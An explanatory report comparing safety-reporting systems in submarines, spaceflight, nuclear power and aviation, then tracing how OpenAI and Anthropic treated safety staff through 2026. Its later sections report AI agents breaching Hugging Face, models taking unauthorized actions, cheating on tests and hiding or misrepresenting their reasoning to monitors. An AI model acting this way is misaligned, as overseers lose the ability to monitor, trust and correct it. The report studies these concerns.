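Anti-retaliation laws at best restore what a worker has lost. Since 2010, the SEC has also been able to pay for information. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the whistleblower can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. People can report anonymously through a lawyer, which makes retaliation harder. By September 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

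Some evidence suggests that financial rewards bring out useful information. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% in other industries. In health care, people who reveal fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers. Health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

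Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos made a better comparison in 2021, using court rulings that made such rewards easier to win in some parts of the country than in others. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits where the rewards had improved. The government also joined a larger share of the lawsuits there, and more of them ended in settlements, which suggests that the extra cases were not weak.

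Rewards also attract poor tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, and more than half came from two people. British financial regulators reviewed the American programs in 2014 and advised against copying them, partly because they saw no evidence that payments increased the number or quality of reports. The 2021 study weakens that objection, but it concerned fraud against the government, which documents such as invoices can often prove.

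Reward programs for reporting safety problems are rarer. Since 2015, a US law has allowed payments for information about motor vehicle defects, and in 2021 the road safety regulator awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported engine faults. As with the SEC's awards, the money came from penalties for breaking the law. An engineer who persuades a company to cancel a dangerous test before anyone breaks a rule would receive nothing, because there would be no penalty to fund an award.

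## Which arrangements get safety concerns heard?

Laws against retaliation mostly compensate people after an employer has punished them. To get a danger fixed in time, an organization has to decide in advance who receives a concern, who must answer it and how soon, and who can stop the work. The US Navy, NASA, the nuclear industry and civil aviation have each made these decisions differently.

### SUBSAFE

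On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. At her last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. Of those tested, 14% were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of all the joints were weak. The Navy believes that at least one of them failed and flooded the engine room.

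Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program that covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. As Sullivan described it, three separate offices must agree before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea. The program manager handles cost and schedule as well as compliance, a technical authority sets the engineering requirements and rules on exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. The program manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official with the other two offices present, and any of the three can halt certification until the problem is resolved. The official must discuss any dissent before signing.

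The evidence is signed records of materials, welds and tests. If a record is missing, the Navy will not certify the work, even if it was done well. Anyone who wants the submarine to sail therefore has to show that it is safe, whereas the engineers who worried about Challenger and Columbia felt they had to prove that the shuttles were unsafe. People also need less courage to object when objecting is part of their job.

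For submarines in service, the squadron in command audits each crew's maintenance. The crew has 15 days to report how it has dealt with a defect that affects certification and 60 days for other defects, and the submarine cannot leave port until the crew has made urgent repairs and the squadron has verified them. The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) examined this system. It reports that in June 2023 a squadron rated the SUBSAFE program aboard the USS New Hampshire below standards and listed six deficiencies, two of them urgent. The crew dealt with all six on time. The evaluation covered only three submarines and relied largely on the Navy's own paperwork, but those records show that audits found faults and that crews reported how they had dealt with them.

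Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. At that rate, it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines and training also improved over those decades, so the SUBSAFE program cannot account for the whole drop in losses.

Success weakened the program for a time. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that people had become complacent and had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy made the safety office independent in 1985, and by 2003 its annual training included a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

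A company building a new kind of machine would struggle to copy SUBSAFE, because the three offices enforce requirements that the Navy has refined on one type of vessel. Even the Navy changed its criteria 37 times in the first 11 years.

### NASA's right to dissent

NASA was already studying the Navy's methods when it lost Columbia. In July 2003, it published suggestions from its exchange with the Navy, including new forums for airing differing opinions (NASA, 2003). The board that investigated the loss then recommended an independent engineering authority. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the agency responded by having officials independently oversee programs in engineering, safety, and health.

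These officials also guide staff through what NASA (2023) calls formal dissent, a disagreement important enough to need a timely decision from higher management. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires the person to have a sound rationale and specifically ask for the process; preferring another option is not enough. According to NASA's training slides, the two sides present their views together to the next level of management, and managers at least two levels above the original decision must be told of the dispute. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal as far as the agency's Administrator.

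An engineer who dissents is entitled to an answer, but the dissent does not stop the work. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and approved the launch. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew safely. Whether or not Griffin was right, he knew about the objections when he approved the launch, unlike the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch.

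The system has since needed fixing. NASA (2018) approved a plan to clarify the technical authorities' roles, find gaps in their independent funding, and explain to staff how to raise a dissent with senior managers. Independent funding matters because an engineer paid from a program's budget is not independent of that program. During the Starliner dispute in 2024, objections reached NASA's leaders, but staff still complained that nobody knew who was making the decisions.

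NASA says dissents have led to changes that improved safety, but outsiders can rarely check such claims. *Stifling Dissent*, by the government watchdog group POGO, found few public success stories for dissent channels across US agencies. It also distinguished channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those, mostly in technical agencies, that have to reach a conclusion on it.

### Nuclear plants and their regulator

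The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants every plant to have a "safety-conscious work environment," which it defines as one where managers encourage staff to raise concerns, review them promptly according to the possible danger, and tell the person who raised them what happened. The NRC (1996) issued a policy statement on this after questions about its handling of retaliation led it to review its own program.

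Many plants also run an employee-concerns program, which takes reports from workers who do not want to go through their managers. Its staff can investigate but cannot shut down the reactor. A worker who wants a shutdown has to persuade the plant's operators or the NRC, which can order one. In guidance to the industry, the NRC said that it expected plants to maintain a safety-conscious environment but that no regulation required one. It also accepted that a separate employee-concerns program might not be practical for a small operator.

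NRC staff have two channels for disagreeing with their agency. An employee who objects to a document under review can file a non-concurrence, and the agency must reply formally in writing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* explains that employees can file a differing professional opinion if their dispute falls outside document review or if they are dissatisfied with the reply to a non-concurrence. A panel examines the opinion, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal. According to the NRC, this second process dates from about 1976, apparently because some staff had been raising technical concerns in public.

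Many NRC staff seem reluctant to use either differing professional opinions or non-concurrences. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of the workforce were willing to raise a concern through a differing professional opinion, and more than half said their colleagues would not use a non-concurrence. In 2015, 13% said fear of reprisal would keep them from disclosing a suspected violation of law. The group is a long-standing critic of the NRC, and the figures are more than ten years old. Some staff may also avoid the formal routes because they can settle disagreements without them.

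### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a crack and eaten away more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the reactor's pressure.

Staff had been recording the warning signs for years, so the plant's managers could learn of them without a whistleblower. Acid had built up on the reactor's lid, and rust clogged filters within days instead of weeks. During refueling in 2000, workers photographed rust-red deposits running down from the lid. Managers restarted the reactor before anyone had finished cleaning the lid.

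The NRC could have shut down Davis-Besse sooner but hesitated. In late 2001, after other plants had found cracks, its staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down for inspection by December 31. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to keep it running until its planned refueling at the end of March, and the two sides settled on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. FirstEnergy had also misled the regulator about its past inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

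The plant's reporting system collected the right facts but did not require anyone to explain them before the restart. SUBSAFE's rules would have kept a submarine in port if an unfinished cleaning affected its certification.

### Reporting to someone who can't punish you

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. Their airline had warned its own pilots but not pilots at competing airlines.

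The FAA responded in 1975 by inviting people to report hazards and offering to waive disciplinary action against anyone who reported an incident within five days. But the reports went to a study group at the FAA's Washington address, and pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which had no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead, under what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

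Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can report hazards or their own mistakes to NASA. NASA removes the names, analyzes the reports and publishes its findings. The FAA is not allowed to use the reports for enforcement. In *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older edition of its rules, the FAA also promised not to seek the reports and noted that NASA had not breached confidentiality in more than 30 years.

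The immunity is limited. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the FAA can still record a violation it learns of in some other way, but it waives the penalty for someone who reported within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. In 1979, aviation groups protested when the FAA moved to narrow the immunity.

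NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System is good at finding hazards that many people encounter separately, such as a confusing chart. It is poorly suited to urgent disputes, because NASA can alert the FAA or a manufacturer but can't ground an aircraft. Reports are also voluntary, and some people file mainly for the immunity, so the number of reports doesn't show how common a hazard is. A company with one experimental vehicle and 20 engineers couldn't use the system in the same way, because everyone would recognize the author of an anonymous report.

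### What the expert panel found at Boeing

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel conducted more than 250 interviews and analyzed seven surveys, then reported in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

Since the crashes, Boeing had created several channels for raising concerns, including a portal called Speak Up in 2019 and, in 2022, an ombudsperson for the employees authorized to approve work for the FAA. The panel found that staff did not understand which channel to use or when, and that they doubted Speak Up would keep them anonymous. They preferred to tell their managers, but the panel could not verify that Boeing recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. People who filed reports did not always hear the outcome.

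At Boeing, a manager who set an employee's pay could end up investigating that employee's report, and some staff hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. The panel thought Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by moving its FAA representatives into a separate organization, but managers could still affect the representatives' salaries and furlough rankings. Some representatives described changes in their managers' behavior and new assignments they had not asked for.

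In Boeing's "Seek, Speak & Listen" program for staff, the panel saw attention to speaking but little or none to seeking or listening. It couldn't judge whether the reforms protecting FAA representatives had worked, because Boeing supplied no measurements when asked. Product safety made up about 4% of executives' annual bonus award for 2022.

The panel relied heavily on what people told it, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them first, which may have made them more guarded. Boeing told CNN that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up but had more to do (*Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*).

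### Boeing since the panel

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Workers had removed the panel for a repair, and nobody had made the required record, so no inspector knew to check it. The NTSB concluded in June 2025 that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

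In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, and Boeing paid the fine the following January. Shepardson (2026), in *Boeing paid $3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, reported that a Boeing employee had pressed an FAA representative to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the representative had found it did not meet the standards. This supports the panel's warning about interference. The fine was the most the law allowed, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026), but a company of Boeing's size can easily afford it.

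The FAA found these violations between September 2023 and February 2024, so they do not show whether Boeing has improved since the panel reported. In July 2026 the agency let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, after months of data that it said showed consistent production quality. Those data are encouraging, but they do not measure whether staff feel safe reporting a problem.

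Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, told a conference in November 2026 that employees keep coming forward if they feel heard, respected and "protected," according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026). He also warned against relying only on dashboards and reports. The day before, Boeing's commercial division had said it would cut 5% of its workforce. Job cuts will test that protection, because a manager can hide retaliation among ordinary layoffs. Also in November, the Transportation Department's inspector general began an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

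### Who decides what counts as an honest mistake?

Boeing's training emphasized "just culture," an idea the psychologist James Reason helped popularize. Under a just culture, an employer punishes recklessness but not honest errors, so people can report their own mistakes without fearing for their jobs. Many versions add a middle category, in which the employer should coach someone who took a shortcut without seeing the risk. Reason suggested asking whether another competent person in the same situation might well have done the same. If so, punishing the individual achieves little.

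The missing door bolts show why this is difficult. The NTSB's findings point to workers whom Boeing had not trained properly, but a manager could still call it careless or even reckless to remove a panel without the required record. That manager may be responsible for the training, the schedule or both.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, argues that who draws the line between error and recklessness matters more than where it is drawn. Drawing it takes judgment, and people judge the same act more harshly when it ends badly. If managers make that judgment alone, a just culture can become a respectable way to blame staff. Defenders of just culture can reply that some conduct deserves punishment, and that published criteria are better than a manager's unguided judgment. Including coworkers or an outsider in the decision would answer much of Dekker's objection.

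A fair disciplinary process does not make a machine safe. The U.S. Navy notes that "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice" in slides on why it verifies so much submarine work.

### When more reports are a good sign

An employer can't tell from the number of reports alone whether its reporting channels work, because few reports could mean either few problems or staff who are afraid to speak up. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analyzed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 companies listed on US stock markets. The data came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems.

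According to a summary of the results by the anti-corruption research center U4, companies whose staff filed more reports had fewer government fines and lawsuits against them, and paid smaller amounts. Stubben and Welch explained in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) that a high count can mean managers are learning of problems early enough to deal with them, and doesn't necessarily mean more wrongdoing. In an article for NAVEX Global (2018), they added that many executive teams had told their compliance officers to aim for zero reports. A company can reach that goal by never telling staff that the reporting system exists.

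The study does not prove that encouraging reports prevents lawsuits, because good management might explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. Companies that used their systems more were also older and more profitable. Many of the reports concerned theft, harassment or accounting, and a hotline that handles those well may be useless for a disputed stress calculation. A sudden rise in reports about one product can also mean that the product has a problem. A company would learn less from the number of reports than from how often investigators confirm them, how long investigations take, and whether the people who reported still work there a year later.

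### Comparing the arrangements

| | Independence | Power to stop work | Feedback to the reporter | Outside visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Separate technical and safety offices, all within the Navy | Each office can block certification | Disputes settled before signature; deadlines for repairs | Occasional inspections and testimony |
| NASA formal dissent | Technical authorities outside the program | None, but the decision moves up | A decision, with a right of appeal | Little unless someone investigates |
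| Plant employee-concerns program | Outside normal management, but the plant pays for it | None | Expected | Workers can also go to the NRC |
| NRC differing professional opinion | A panel within the agency | None | A decision, with a right of appeal | Limited |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA, which cannot punish the reporter | None | Little on individual reports | NASA publishes findings without names |
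| Boeing's channels, as of 2024 | Managers could investigate reports from their own staff | FAA representatives could withhold approval | Inconsistent | The FAA oversees its representatives |

No arrangement does well in every column, partly because some of these qualities conflict. NASA removes names from aviation hazard reports to protect the people who file them, which makes it hard to tell those people what came of their reports. Engineers who file a formal dissent get an answer, but everyone involved knows who they are. An organization therefore needs at least two channels, a confidential one for people who fear punishment and an open one for technical disputes that need a decision.

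The power to stop work is the rarest feature of these arrangements, and with good reason. If any worried employee could halt a program indefinitely, false alarms would soon lead managers to take the power away. The Navy gives it to a few qualified offices, and only for judging whether the submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding.

A small company cannot staff three independent offices, but it could give the technical veto to an outside body. OceanGate fired the engineer who refused to approve its cracked hull, which it could not have done to an employee of a classification society. But an outside veto would have bound OceanGate only if a regulator had enforced it.

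## How have AI companies treated staff who raise safety concerns?

In the United States, companies can train frontier AI models without outside approval, so staff who see a danger depend heavily on their own managers. Since 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has dismissed at least six people who worked on safety or had objected to a product. The reported reason was always something other than their safety work or objections, usually the handling of confidential information. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on any of these cases.

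Much of the public record concerns OpenAI and comes from people who left unhappy. Employees who raised a problem and saw it fixed seldom talk to reporters. There are fewer known cases from other companies, which may mean that those companies listen better or that their staff speak up less.

### Exit agreements and departures in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities. He said he gave up his equity (his financial stake in the company) so that he could criticize it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In May, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned.

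Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, had not known about the provision, and had never taken back anyone's equity. Vox then published company documents containing such a provision and his signature, though he may have signed them without reading it. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. The threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if the company never acts on it, and nobody knows how many people had held back.

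Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power, but Leike said the team was "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI closed the team that week, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. The company has not published how much computing power the team received, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short of the promise.

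OpenAI had fired two other Superalignment researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April, reportedly for leaking. Aschenbrenner says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In 2023, he had warned colleagues that the Chinese authorities might obtain OpenAI's technology. He says a security memo was a major reason for his firing, which OpenAI denies.

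In June 2024, 13 people published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn." Most were current or former OpenAI employees, and six were anonymous. The Verge reported that the letter asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement clauses, set up an anonymous way to report problems, let staff raise concerns in public, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Under the letter's proposals, staff could disclose confidential information only after other ways of raising concerns had failed, but a company could still reasonably worry about an employee deciding alone that this had happened.

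The following month, five senators questioned Altman about OpenAI's employee agreements. Staff had said the company rushed safety tests of its latest model, and anonymous whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Whistleblower Network News. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to Altman that a former OpenAI employee had reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on search users in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. Microsoft denied this at first, then confirmed it.

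### Objections in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that the feature would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were inadequate, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by the campaign group Demand Progress in *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026). The reported reason for her dismissal was a male colleague's accusation of sex discrimination, which she called false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised. Outsiders have too little evidence to judge whether the accusation was true or whether her objections influenced how the company handled it.

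The same press release cites a Reuters report about warnings at Meta. Employees said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for chatbots while staff were building romantic ones that minors could use.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that he left partly to write poetry, and that an OpenAI researcher also quit that week over ethical concerns. Sharma wrote in his letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to act on their values, but he did not name a specific decision, so the letter gives little evidence of how Anthropic handles objections.

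Other employees organized without leaving. In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, Fortune (2026) reported. KEYT put the number at nearly 1,400 and said the signers urged the US government to regulate the industry. A company cannot easily punish that many people or dismiss them as one difficult colleague, the problem Rodney Rocha described at NASA. But the signers, who addressed their letter partly to the government, were asking much less of their employers than staff who demand that a particular product be canceled.

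On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a fairly junior Anthropic researcher, resigned with a post on X that more than 100 million people saw. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He said executives expressed this fear in private but softened it for the press. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had left two months before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from making Anthropic's products seem powerful.

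Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right, and Fortune reported that he was one of two current employees to agree publicly. Anthropic responded that it had always acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The company also favored legally enforceable ways for rival companies to coordinate releases, much as Coxon did.

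A senior employee's open agreement with a critic suggests that Anthropic tolerates some dissent. But Coxon was criticizing a race that Anthropic's leaders also describe as dangerous. A harder test would be how the company treats someone who publicly opposes one of its specific decisions.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI, had argued for keeping AI systems "monitorable," meaning that people can follow how a system reaches its decisions. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehavior. In the summer of 2026, the three worried that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning unseen.

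Balesni drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Greenblatt had written a similar proposal.

OpenAI's AI agents broke into the software company Hugging Face that July. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigate, and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak says he argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI says Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property.

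On September 1, the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story "confused," but the company began a leak investigation within weeks. The Wall Street Journal later reconstructed the investigation in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, available from Hindustan Times.

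According to the Journal, security officers called in several employees, including Wang, Korbak and Balesni, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of those chats were set to delete messages automatically. About a week later, on October 1, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

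| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, without details | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake, and reported it |

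Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that he received nothing in writing. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning about the loss of monitorability. OpenAI told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access in itself, which makes the reason she says she was given harder to understand.

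The three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety and oversight bodies on October 8. They denied leaking to The Information and said they had followed the company's norms at the time. They also warned that the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak," according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to preserve monitorability, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. The letter also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

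OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of honest mistakes. In the full statement, in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI also agreed with the researchers about monitorability and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

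OpenAI told NPR that the three fired employees had broken rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with the outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* reported that the company did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies they had violated.

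On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked for a promise that it would not fire people who shared safety information. Constantin (2026) reported in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* that they set a deadline of November 13. OpenAI is not known to have published an answer, and the lawmakers could not compel one because they were in the minority party.

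### What remains unproven

No public evidence shows that Wang, Korbak or Balesni leaked anything, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. There is also no public proof that OpenAI fired the three for their views on safety.

The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the stated reasons were probably pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person. The differences alone are poor evidence, since the three people could have broken different rules. It is more troubling that all three say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they were accused of mishandling. The company may have good reasons not to publish the details, but it could still have given them to the people it accused.

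OpenAI did have secrets to protect. On October 13, the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Investigators also can't confirm what someone shared in disappearing messages. Korbak calls these messages a basic security practice, and they are common among people who worry about hackers, but using them made it harder for him and Balesni to prove their innocence.

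A Reuters investigation into OpenAI's security gives Wang's explanation some indirect support. Five people told Reuters that staff had warned executives and directors about overly broad access to internal documents, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* adds that the first warnings came before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. OpenAI says it kept its most sensitive work in separate, restricted systems. Loose controls could easily have left Wang with access she no longer needed, but that does not show what she did with it.

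Both sides could also be partly right, if the three broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in an employee who had not criticized it. To find out, an investigator would need to know what happened to the other people security officers questioned, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone else for using Signal. If colleagues who had done the same things but never criticized the company kept their jobs, that would be strong evidence of retaliation.

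The firings may discourage other staff, whatever the real reason for them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He is not a neutral witness, and no survey confirms his account. But OpenAI dismissed three prominent advocates of outside scrutiny without explaining which conduct it considered unacceptable, so a cautious employee could reasonably decide to avoid outside researchers altogether.

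### Warnings about unreleased models

On November 24, Axios reported that staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether the companies could safely release their most powerful models. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the discussions included whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones.

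The sources had two main technical worries. The first was that companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and a capable model can learn to cheat on the tests or get around restrictions. The second was that models were increasingly hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that would satisfy human monitors, the problem Wang, Korbak and Balesni had warned about. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes one researcher's prediction that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully."

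Anthropic's answer to Axios was that a model is not safe merely because only the company's own staff can use it. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back releases "even when it costs us." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Some employees still feared that executives would put profit first.

Two dozen sources are a lot for one article but a tiny share of the two companies' staff. They disagreed, with some expecting technical fixes and others wanting training to stop. Inc. Russia pointed out that outsiders cannot assess the danger because the companies keep the details of these models secret. The article is better evidence that staff were having these arguments than that either side was right. The sources spoke to a reporter anonymously, which suggests that they did not feel able to say the same things openly, though they may simply have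 signed confidentiality agreements.

### Written policies and how outsiders rate them

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, which it made public in 2024, forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith. The company announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, and it said in July that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's main safety policy let staff anonymously report violations to the officer responsible for the policy. Complaints about that officer could go to the board, and Anthropic promised to protect staff from retaliation. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements in some severance deals. In 2024 it said it was removing them, and promised that any future ones would not prevent people from raising safety concerns.

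Anthropic's reporting channel covered violations of the company's own policy, so it did not clearly cover a danger the company had not anticipated when it wrote the policy. OpenAI's hotline can accept a complaint about almost anything, but it is poorly suited to a technical dispute about whether a new design will make a model harder to monitor, because someone needs to decide such a dispute and explain the decision. Neither company is known to publish how many reports it receives, how many it confirms, or whether the people who made them still work there a year later.

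Independent groups have scored the companies' commitments, but the best-known scores predate the events of 2026. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C for safety overall. It found that only OpenAI, among the companies it assessed, had published its full whistleblowing policy. The same month, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33% for risk management, the two highest scores.

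These scores measure what companies disclose and promise better than how they behave. Some of the evidence came from the companies themselves, such as OpenAI's survey answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which listed METR and Apollo Research among its outside testers. A company can earn credit for publishing a policy against retaliation and still retaliate. The overall scores also combine many topics, so Anthropic's C+ is not a grade for how it responds to an employee's objection.

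### Promises, pauses and delays

Leaders' sacrifices for safety are better evidence of their priorities than written policies. The record before the summer of 2026 was poor at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team amid complaints that the team had not received the computing power it needed. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Anthropic could argue that pausing alone would only let less careful rivals move ahead, but a pledge that lapses when competitors catch up offers little protection against production pressure.

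By September, both companies had paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions, though Fortune noted that both were said to be working on more powerful models. OpenAI later paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On November 18, it acknowledged that it had delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to bring the model up to its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Such delays can send customers to a competitor, so they are more convincing than statements of concern.

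But OpenAI acted mainly after its agents had caused harm. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

Later evidence suggests better monitoring might have helped. Constantin reported that, at the end of October, OpenAI said its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the Hugging Face incident. The monitors might have done worse in July, because engineers can more easily detect an attack when they know what it looked like. But even a much shorter warning could have given someone time to stop the agents.

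In August 2026, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers in its production division to work on improving security, according to one of Reuters' sources. Staff had first raised the security problem more than three years earlier.

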